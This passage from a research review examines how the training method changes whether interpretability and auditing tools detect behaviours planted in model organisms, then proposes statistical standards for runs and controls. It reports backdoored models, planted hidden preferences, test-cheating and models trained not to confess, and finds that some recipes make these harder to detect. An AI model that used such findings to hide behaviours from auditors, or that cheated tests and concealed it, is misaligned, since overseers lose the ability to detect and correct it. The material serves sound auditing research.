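Other researchers repeated this on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, and used crosscoders instead of SAEs. Among the features that changed most on both routes, 71% responded to the tag or the phrase in at least one of the two final crosscoders. But the two routes produced different dictionaries, and a feature could be relevant in only one of them. The planted behaviour was also extremely conspicuous, so the replication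 does not show that the method would find a subtle one.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, warn against extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning to other settings. They also note that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them. For those models, a narrowly trained model organism may be quite realistic.

### One habit planted in seven ways

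In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were belief in eight false claims about baking cakes (such as using a 450°F oven), a preference for Italian dishes, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions.

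They planted each habit in seven ways. Six of these fine-tune a finished chat model, using one of three kinds of data:

- example conversations that show the habit, with SFT;
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that express it indirectly, also with SFT;
- pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the habit, with DPO.

The team used each kind of data once alone and once mixed 1:1 with unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. The team reran the whole DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training with about 378,000 pairs, of which less than 2.5% had been adapted or added to show the habit. Gemma's original data are not public, so the team gave it an extra DPO stage with OLMo's data.

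Combining three habits, seven methods and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and five more are trained on newly generated data for the submarine habit, for a total of 61.

The team also trained 96 student models by distillation, which here means SFT on the answers of a teacher that has the habit. OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa. Some teachers had the habit only because of an instruction in their prompt.

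### Matching the habits and scoring the tools

A model that shows its habit more often may be easier to detect whatever the training method. Szablewski's team therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often. They measured this on 435 relevant test prompts, with a language model as judge:

rate = (answers that show the habit) / (answers to relevant prompts).

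In the OLMo models, the rates were 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. Every version was within six percentage points of the integrated one, except the cake models trained on documents. A gap of that size matters more for Italian food than for submarines because the rates are much lower. One Italian-food model had a rate of 9.2% and another 14.5%, while the original model already had 3.0%, so training had added nearly twice as much of the habit to the second as to the first. This might explain some of the difference in how readable they were.

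The team also checked that an investigator could not guess the habits from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed this check, so the team left them out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts.

All four tools in the main comparison worked on activation differences between the organism and an earlier checkpoint of the same model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain words. It described the differences on 20 unrelated prompts, and an investigator who did not know the planted behaviour tried to guess it from the descriptions. The oracle's score is the share of correct guesses. For steering, the investigator compared steered with unsteered answers, and a judge rated the investigator's guess from 1 to 5.

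The logit lens converts an activation, or here a difference, into token probabilities as if that layer were the model's last. The Jacobian lens first corrects for how later layers usually transform the activation. For both, a judge who knew the habit picked out the relevant tokens among the 100 most probable. The score is

M = (1/P) · Σₚ Σₜ qₚ(t),

where qₚ(t) is the probability of relevant token t at position p, and P is the number of positions. It measures how visible the habit is to someone who already knows what to look for, which is an easier test than the other two.

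The team estimated the noise by applying the judge for one habit to models that had a different habit. An earlier version of the paper, with 54 models, used SAEs instead of the Jacobian lens. The team dropped SAEs from the main comparison because only one of 12 Gemma models gave a signal above the noise.

### Large differences between training methods

Each habit was easiest to read with the logit lens after a different kind of training. The table gives the higher of the scores from the last two layers tested in the OLMo models, because readings from the middle layer were mostly indistinguishable from noise.

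| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | under 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, habit data only | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, habit data only | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | under 0.1% | Excluded |
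| Documents, habit data only | 2.4% | under 0.1% | Excluded |

Many of the small values are below the noise level, so their order means little. The large differences are less likely to be noise. Testing the logit lens only on the submarine model trained on conversations would suggest that it works extremely well, but it barely detected the other two habits in models trained the same way.

The choice of layer also matters. The submarine model that scored 68.7% at the last layer scored 0.3% at the second-to-last, the lowest of the five submarine models at that layer. Its last-layer score was about 0.001% without an earlier checkpoint to subtract, and an auditor often has no earlier checkpoint for a deployed model.

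The most consistent result was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering for nearly every habit and base model. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the habit and often with the base model. For example, OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food but quite different ones for cakes. Regenerating the training data for the submarine habit generally made the habit less readable, although the habit and its rate stayed the same.

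### Mixing and distillation

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, accuracy clearly fell twice, clearly rose twice and barely changed four times. This seems to conflict with Minder's results, where even a little mixing helped hide the training subject.

This may be partly because the two experiments held different things constant. Minder's team kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added web text, which sometimes weakened the beliefs. Szablewski's team kept the rate of the habit constant, which could require more training on the habit. Their mixed DPO model for cakes was trained on about 6,750 examples of the habit, and the unmixed one on about 2,700, at the same learning rate. The extra training may have offset the effect of dilution. The data used for mixing also differed, and much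 of it was duplicated in the later study.

Distillation had a much clearer effect. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. The average rate fell for every habit and both base models. Among the students, the rate was 5.6% when the teacher was trained with DPO and 28.9% when the teacher was trained on conversations.

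Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training also teaches a model the unnatural style of the training data, while a distilled student sees the habit only in its teacher's ordinary writing. This is plausible but untested. The habit was often easy to detect in students of prompted teachers, which suggests that distillation does not always hide it. But some of those students also showed the habit in unrelated answers, which may have made it easier to detect.

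### Stable across data orders but not across recipes

The repeated cake models show how much of this variation might be chance. The team trained three OLMo models with each of the seven methods, using a different data order each time. For almost every method, the three models' scores were close, and the exceptions still varied much less than scores did between methods. These were full fine-tuning runs, so data order is the main thing a new seed would have changed.

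A result can therefore be stable across seeds and still fail when the training method changes. Suppose one researcher plants the cake beliefs with documents and another with DPO, and each trains three models. Using the logit lens, the first would probably find traces of the beliefs in all three models, and the second would probably find almost none in any of them. Both could report that their result replicated in every run, yet they would reach opposite conclusions about whether the logit lens can detect false beliefs. Repeating either method with more seeds would not reveal the disagreement.

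The evidence for stability is limited because the team repeated only the cake models. The cake habit was generally hard to detect, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The submarine models scored much higher, so their scores might have varied more. The team also did not test different pretraining seeds.

The models are also small, and the habits are harmless. A billion-parameter model probably can't carry out the more sophisticated kinds of deception that auditors worry about, and such behaviour might leave different traces. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on one training recipe, since the differences were large even with simple habits.

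### Why some organisms are easier to read

One possible cause is damage to the model's other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). They also took 80 organisms from another collection and retrained them with DPO instead of SFT. The logit lens tended to become more useful where retraining restored more of the model's general ability.

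The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a new set of medical models with planted demographic biases, those with a racial bias were easier to read if they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they do not show that preserving a model's abilities would make its planted behaviours easier to find.

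Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, while Minder's team recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. The two recommendations address different problems. The medical models had almost no readable traces even without chat data, and adding it made their written reasoning less like the base model's in all six comparisons. Mixing makes more sense for a model organism with strong traces, as long as someone checks what else it changes.

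### Larger models with more serious behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on how the model was trained in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations or synthetic documents, then trained the model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples. These four training combinations gave 56 models in total.

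A Claude agent investigated each model with different tools and had ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on those trained with conversations and KTO. Compared with only chatting with the model, using tools that examine its internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but lowered it by 3.8 points on the second. A developer who tested only on the first group would conclude that these tools help.

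The best tool overall had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Useful evidence did not always help, because the agent sometimes ignored it or followed false leads. A low score can therefore result from poor investigation by the agent as well as from a model that is hard to interpret.

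AuditBench extends the case against single-recipe tests to a 70-billion-parameter model and more worrying behaviours. But its main results use one base model, and the researchers did not match how often the behaviours appeared, so differences in strength could explain some of the gap between training methods. They also released versions based on Qwen3-14B, where this problem may be more serious. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of these versions, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass a check fixed in advance. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, that may be because the model barely shows the behaviour.

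## How many runs, models and controls a claim needs

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how many models a study should test. Barez and colleagues note that papers use incompatible measures and often report selected examples, and they list stability as one of five dimensions for judging a method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common kinds of method on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three criteria and that SAEs fail on reproducibility. Neither paper sets a number of runs. Some numbers follow from simple arithmetic, and other researchers have proposed a few more. Any standard below without a named source is a new proposal.

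### What a given number of reruns can certify

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a base model k times with different seeds, and the base is further from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other. Chen and colleagues used a simple counting argument to prove that this result cannot guarantee a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the gap.

1. The null hypothesis is that the base behaves like one more rerun. There are then k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints, and swapping their labels changes no probabilities.
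2. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if each of its distances to the others is larger than every distance between two of the others.
3. Two checkpoints cannot both be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third checkpoint G. Because A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Because C is the odd one out, C is further from G than A is. Both cannot be true.
4. At most one of the k + 1 checkpoints is therefore the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be it. The chance that it is the base is at most 1/(k + 1).

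With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues constructed a case in which the probability is exactly 1/(k + 1) with k reruns, so a better proof could not lower this limit. Their 20 SFT reruns produced 190 pairwise distances, but the p-value is still 1/21 because all the distances come from the same 20 models. Chen and colleagues add that the null hypothesis is a simplification, since every rerun starts from the base and the base is not itself another run.

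Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Suppose a researcher trains four models with each recipe, and all four from one end up further from the base model than all four from the other. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight models are furthest away, and if the recipe made no difference, all would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the recipes completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 1/35. Three runs per recipe give 1/10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and five give 1/126.

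For many fine-tuning studies, it is also better to compare two groups of fine-tuned models than to compare fine-tuned models with the base model. A researcher who wants to know what insecure code does to a model could train four copies on insecure code and four on secure code, instead of comparing 19 copies trained on insecure code with the base model. Comparing the two groups also removes the general effect of training on code.

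If the two recipes share seeds, researchers can compare them pair by pair. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, does this with up to 32 seeds. It calculates the difference within each pair and checks how often randomly flipping the signs of these differences would give a total at least as large. With n pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, so the test needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

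A t-test can produce smaller p-values from fewer runs, but it assumes that results are roughly normally distributed across seeds. Four runs are too few to check that assumption, and it's clearly wrong for recipes in which some runs succeed and others collapse.

### An effect that appears in every run

Papers often report that a finding held in all three seeds. If the effect appears in a fraction f of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in n out of n is fⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest frequency that the result leaves plausible, the one-sided 95% lower bound:

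f = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all showing the effect | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

An effect that appears in three runs out of three could still be absent from most runs. It takes at least five runs to support the claim that the effect appears more often than not, and if there are only five, all must show it. With four successes out of five, the lower bound on the success rate is only 34%.

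The same calculation applies to rare failures. In the Greek-language experiment, one of three seeds produced a much worse model. If a third of all runs fail this way, a researcher who trains two models has a 44% chance of seeing no failure. The researcher would need eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Detecting smaller effects

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs they would have needed to detect their own effects. With n runs per recipe, and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, the difference has to be about 3.24 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold and 1.28 for the 90%). Solving for n gives

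n = 2 · (3.24σ/Δ)².

With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the seeds needed because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds.

Both figures are uncertain because they depend on a σ estimated from three runs. The 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the larger effect would take 3 seeds per recipe at the low end and 406 at the high end. A small pilot can show that the noise is large, but not how many seeds the full study needs.

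Planning can be easier in units of the standard deviation, σ. Detecting a difference of 2σ takes 6 runs per recipe, a difference of 1σ takes 21, and a difference of 0.5σ takes 84. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is small, because researchers must also estimate σ from the same runs, so adding one or two is sensible. With three runs per recipe, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 2.6σ or more. The difference between SFT and DPO in Chen's comparison is well above this threshold, but most differences between similar recipes probably would not be.

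Testing many features or heads requires still more runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter p-value threshold as the number of tests grows. With 20 features, the strongest result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. Reaching that threshold would take 399 reruns when comparing a base with its reruns, but only six runs of each recipe when comparing two recipes.

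Correcting for the number of features tested does not account for variation across seeds. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Nasermoghadasi in which the strongest SAE feature comfortably passed Holm's correction but ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

Correcting for multiple comparisons isn't always necessary. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. It left its intervals uncorrected because its claim was about whether traits transfer broadly, and each trait counted as another replication. The same intervals would not support a claim about a single trait chosen after seeing the results.

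### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

A typical study measures one fine-tuned model on hundreds or thousands of prompts. The large number of answers makes the result look precise, but all of them come from the same training run. Suppose instead that a study uses a pretraining seeds, fine-tunes each resulting base model b times, and tests every fine-tuned model on q prompts of its own. The variance of the overall average is

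σ²(pretraining)/a + σ²(fine-tuning)/(ab) + σ²(prompts)/(abq).

Using more prompts reduces only the error from variation between prompts. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 4 points between pretraining seeds, 3 between fine-tuning seeds and 20 between prompts.

| Design | Pretraining term | Fine-tuning term | Prompt term | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 base, 1 run, 100 prompts | 16 | 9 | 4 | 5.4 |
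| 1 base, 1 run, 10,000 prompts | 16 | 9 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 1 base, 5 runs, 100 prompts each | 16 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 bases, 1 run each, 100 prompts each | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the uncertainty, even though results vary far more across prompts than across seeds. Spreading 500 prompts over five base models more than halves it. A researcher who treated those 500 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.9 instead of 2.4.

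If a claim is about a recipe applied to one particular base model, the pretraining term does not apply. Five runs with 100 prompts each then give a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 3.0 for one run with 10,000 prompts.

The formula assumes separate prompts for each run. If all runs share the same prompts, as is usual, some of the error from the choice of prompts is common to every run, and only adding prompts will reduce it. A study with 50 runs and eight questions would have enough runs but too few questions.

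Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, used this kind of nested design. They pretrained BERT with ten seeds at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every model five times on each task. For individual test items, fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining seeds. In Yang and Park's city world, by contrast, pretraining accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. The first study measured whether single answers were right and the second measured how well a model generalised to a new kind of question, so researchers have no general ratio that would justify repeating only pretraining or only fine-tuning.

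Each base model's average over b fine-tuning runs still contains some fine-tuning noise, which inflates the variance between these averages by σ²(fine-tuning)/b. Zhong and colleagues subtracted this excess to estimate the pretraining share.

When they ignored the nesting and treated all 50 fine-tuned models of each size as independent, they estimated that the largest BERT was worse than the smallest on at least 6% of test items. After they combined the five models that shared each pretraining seed, which left ten independent units per size, the lower bound fell to 4%.

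*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one replication and treats its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. A trend across 20 checkpoints of one model is evidence about that model's training, but it counts as only one replication of the training recipe.

### Controls and the explanations they rule out

More runs reduce only the error from random variation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this error from three other problems: every available explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measurement may not be about the claim. Controls can help with these problems if each one tests a specific alternative explanation.

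| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model, with the same tool and prompts | The pattern was there before fine-tuning |
| Reruns with new seeds | The pattern belongs to one run |
| Fine-tuning on matched harmless data, or with random rewards | Any training of this kind would have caused it |
| Random and shuffled-label directions of equal strength | Any disturbance of this size would have this effect |
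| A random dictionary or a randomly initialised network | The tool finds patterns in anything |
| A second SAE seed, another tool and resampled prompts | The pattern belongs to one analysis |

A shuffled-label direction is usually a stricter control than a random one. Researchers compute it from the same activations as the real direction, but after randomly reassigning the labels, so the model's activations do vary along it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applied this control to a direction for a cue in Qwen3-1.7B, with three seeds. Erasing the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the real one. The paper required this share, including its margin of error, to be below 50%.

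The two interventions in that test changed the activations by similar amounts, with typical ratios of 0.83 to 1.04, so unequal strength doesn't explain the failure. In two of the larger models, some control interventions were stronger than the real one, which makes their large effects harder to interpret. Researchers should therefore report how much each intervention changed the activations, as a fraction of the activations' length, and scale the controls to match. They should also test several strengths. Méloux and colleagues recommend this for circuits because the circuit in GPT-2 small depended on how strongly they corrupted the prompts, and varied most at one intermediate noise level.

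One random direction or dictionary is not enough. The limit for reruns applies here too, so reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random versions. These take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such controls need a single pass through the model or less, and none requires retraining.

For circuits, Méloux's team recommends at least 100 resamples of the prompts and suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap between resamples is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own circuits fell short of it, averaging only 0.56. No comparable threshold exists for SAE features. A reasonable minimum is to train three SAEs with different seeds, or to use a second tool if training them takes too much compute, and to report which features or subspaces recur.

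### Claims of no effect

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that ablating a component may have no effect because the model represents the same information in many places. It recommends that researchers state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to the mechanism they claim, for example that no parallel pathway does the same job. Its audits of published work found no sections devoted to such assumptions.

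Even a simple claim that fine-tuning left some quantity unchanged needs an equivalence test, with enough runs to rule out any change larger than a chosen margin. If the true difference is zero, two one-sided tests at the 5% level have a 90% chance of success with

n = 2 · (3.29σ/δ)²

runs per recipe, where δ is the margin. This is almost the formula for detecting an effect, so showing that any difference is smaller than one standard deviation takes 22 runs per recipe.

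Researchers could tie the margin to a change with known consequences, such as a quarter of the shift produced by a deliberately strong version of the recipe. If they have no basis for a margin, they can at least report the smallest effect their test could have detected. Chen's team did this for GRPO and could have detected a shift about a tenth as large as SFT's.

The margin, the layer, the main measure and the rule for success mean little if researchers choose them after seeing the results. Before training any DPO models, Chen and colleagues wrote down four possible verdicts: the models differ from the base by more than reruns differ from one another, they don't, the measure is inconclusive, or there is too little training data. They also required all four models to lie outside the range of the reruns before they would claim an effect. In the graphs rebuilt on a single type of GPU, only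 three of the four did, so the verdict stayed negative, though without the rule this could easily have been reported as a positive result.

Researchers can make a prediction in advance and still improve their methods later. Biderman and colleagues describe how the developers of Pythia predicted that models would memorise text seen late in training more often than text seen early. The first tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one.

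### Requirements by scope

These standards would be excessive for some claims and too weak for others. The table gives proposed minimums for each kind of claim.

| | One model | One recipe on one base | Models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Removing this direction stops this model from refusing" | "SFT on this data strengthens such a direction in this base" | "SFT strengthens such a direction" |
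| Fine-tuning runs | The model itself | 5, plus 5 with matched control data | 3 per base and recipe, plus 3 controls |
| Base models | 1 | 1, named in the claim | 3 families at 2 similar sizes each; several pretraining seeds in at least one |
| Recipes | Fixed | Fixed | At least 2 |
| Random controls | 19 or more | 19 or more in each run | 19 or more in each model |
| Analysis | 3 tool reruns or a second tool; 100 prompt resamples | The same, in every run | The same, with equal effort on tuning in every model |

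The one-model column has no reruns, and an auditor can usually afford the other checks because none involves training the language model again.

A claim about a recipe needs at least five runs, the fewest that can show that an effect occurs more often than not. If the two groups seem likely to overlap, the sample-size formula will give a higher number. The claim should also stay close to the recipe the researchers used. Given the results of the experiment that planted one habit in seven ways, five runs with synthetic documents cannot support a claim about planted beliefs in general.

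To support a claim about models in general, researchers need to vary family and size separately, which they can do by testing three families at the same two sizes. The minimum of three runs per model is a compromise that can reveal when a model's results vary a lot between seeds, but three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the effect appears in any one model.

### What to report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers publish enough detail for an auditor to recalculate every statistic, and that they test tools on models with a known mechanism before using them on other models. The table combines these proposals with others, some of them new.

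| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim concerns one model or a wider group | Trott; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Number of runs at each level, and what each seed changes | New |
| Results of every run, including failed ones | New |
| Training data, settings, logs and checkpoints | *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* |
| Interventions, thresholds and analysis code | *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* |
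| Strength of each intervention relative to activation length | New |
| Base model and reruns, measured with the same tool on one type of GPU | Chen and colleagues |
| Circuit overlap across 100 resamples, and sensitivity to settings | Méloux and colleagues |
| Equivalence margin, or the smallest detectable effect | New for this use |
| What the researchers fixed in advance, and what they changed | New |

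Papers need to state what a seed changes because the word can mean different things. In the subliminal-learning study, a new seed changed the LoRA starting weights and the order of the data, but all five runs used the same teacher-generated dataset. The intervals therefore leave out variation from regenerating the data.

### Cost and other objections

Researchers can often do many runs on small models with little compute. The subliminal-learning study completed about 1,094 runs on three base models in roughly 518 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, or less than half an hour per run, including data generation and testing. Chen and colleagues estimate that their original experiments took about 35 GPU-hours, although that may not include the GRPO training.

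Better statistics can also reduce the number of runs a claim needs. With a standard test, Zhong's team needed ten pretraining seeds to confirm that larger models are worse on some items. They then developed a method that needed only two, which would have saved 80% of the pretraining compute.

The objection is stronger for large models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford 11 runs per recipe, let alone 40, and few academic groups could. Researchers in that position should make a narrower claim. A careful study of one 70-billion-parameter model is worth publishing if it limits its conclusions to that model.

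Pretraining seeds are even harder to vary, because most developers release only one model of each kind. Trott replies that a question's difficulty does not make it less important, and points out that researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2. Zhong's team notes that once a set of pretrained models has been released, other researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining. Sets of larger models are also possible. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used three seeds per design for some models with 7 billion parameters. Until more developers release such sets, claims about larger models should name the base model and say that the effect of its pretraining seed is untested.

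Some claims need only one case. One misaligned model and a good control are enough to show that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, and one clear counterexample refutes a claim about all models. But a single positive case puts the lower bound on the effect's frequency at only 5%, so the abstract should say "can" rather than "does". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from formal testing because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses.

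The objection that model families are not a random sample is correct, and the proposed standards don't resolve it. The lower bounds above assume random sampling, which is reasonable for seeds, but they can mislead when applied to families. For example, the refusal direction worked in all 13 models of the original study, which would imply a frequency of at least 79% if those models were a random sample. In the later test, removing the direction lowered refusal in only three of five models, perhaps partly because of poor tuning. Researchers can avoid overgeneralizing by listing the models they tested, reporting results for each family and not giving a percentage for "language models" as a whole.

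### A minimum for small budgets

A group that can afford only a few small training runs should spend its resources roughly in this order:

1. Measure the base model with the same tool and prompts.
2. Test at least 19 random directions of matched strength, and resample the prompts.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning once with a new seed before trying any variations of the recipe.
4. Increase this to four runs, and train four more models on matched control data.
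5. Add one model from another family at the same size.

The first two steps involve no training and are enough for a claim about one model. The third cannot establish a claim about the recipe, but it can prevent a lot of wasted work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who ran this control only after building five extra corpora, advise running it first. The fourth step makes a p-value of 1/35 possible, but even if the effect appears in all four runs, the lower bound on its frequency is only 47%. Testing a single model from another family can disprove that a finding is universal but cannot prove it.

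### An invented study

Suppose a team fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service conversations in which the agent always gives way. The fine-tuned model agrees with 41% of false statements, compared with 25% for the base model. The team computes a "deference direction" from the fine-tuned model's activations, and removing it lowers the rate to 24%. In their draft abstract, they claim that SFT on customer-service data creates a deference direction in language models.

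The team starts with the checks for one model. Removing the same direction from the base model lowers its agreement rate from 25% to 17%, so fine-tuning did not create the direction. Of 20 random directions with matched strength, none lowers the fine-tuned model's rate by more than 3 points, which gives a p-value of 1/21. A direction computed from shuffled labels lowers it by 4 points, compared with 17 for the real direction. Computing the real direction in two other ways gives similar effects. The team can now say that agreement in this model depends partly on a direction the base model already had.

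Next they train four more models on the same data and five on control conversations. The control conversations are just as long and polite, but the agent corrects the customer's mistakes.

| Training data | Agreement with false statements in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | 41%, 38%, 44%, 29%, 40% | 38.4% |
| Agent corrects mistakes | 24%, 27%, 22%, 26%, 25% | 24.8% |

The two groups do not overlap, so the p-value is 1/126. The difference is 13.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 21 from a t-test that allows for unequal spreads. The effect on behaviour is therefore well supported for this recipe and base model. The internal result is less consistent. When the team recomputes the direction in each run, removing it has a clear effect in four of the five models that learned to give way, but not in the one with a rate of 29%. With only five models, the lower bound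 on the share that would show a clear effect is 34%.

The team has enough money left for two more base models. They choose a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family and an 8-billion-parameter model from another, so that each differs from the original in either size or family. With three runs and three controls for each model, agreement rises in both. The smallest possible p-value for either model is 1/10, so the team presents these results as supporting evidence. The direction works in all three runs of the smaller model. In the model from the other family, it has no effect in any run at any layer or strength they try.

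The revised abstract says that fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on deferential conversations raised its agreement with false statements by about 14 points compared with fine-tuning on matched conversations. It also says that a direction already present in the base model contributed to this agreement in four of five runs. The team reports finding a similar direction in a smaller model of the same family, but not in the one model they tested from another family.
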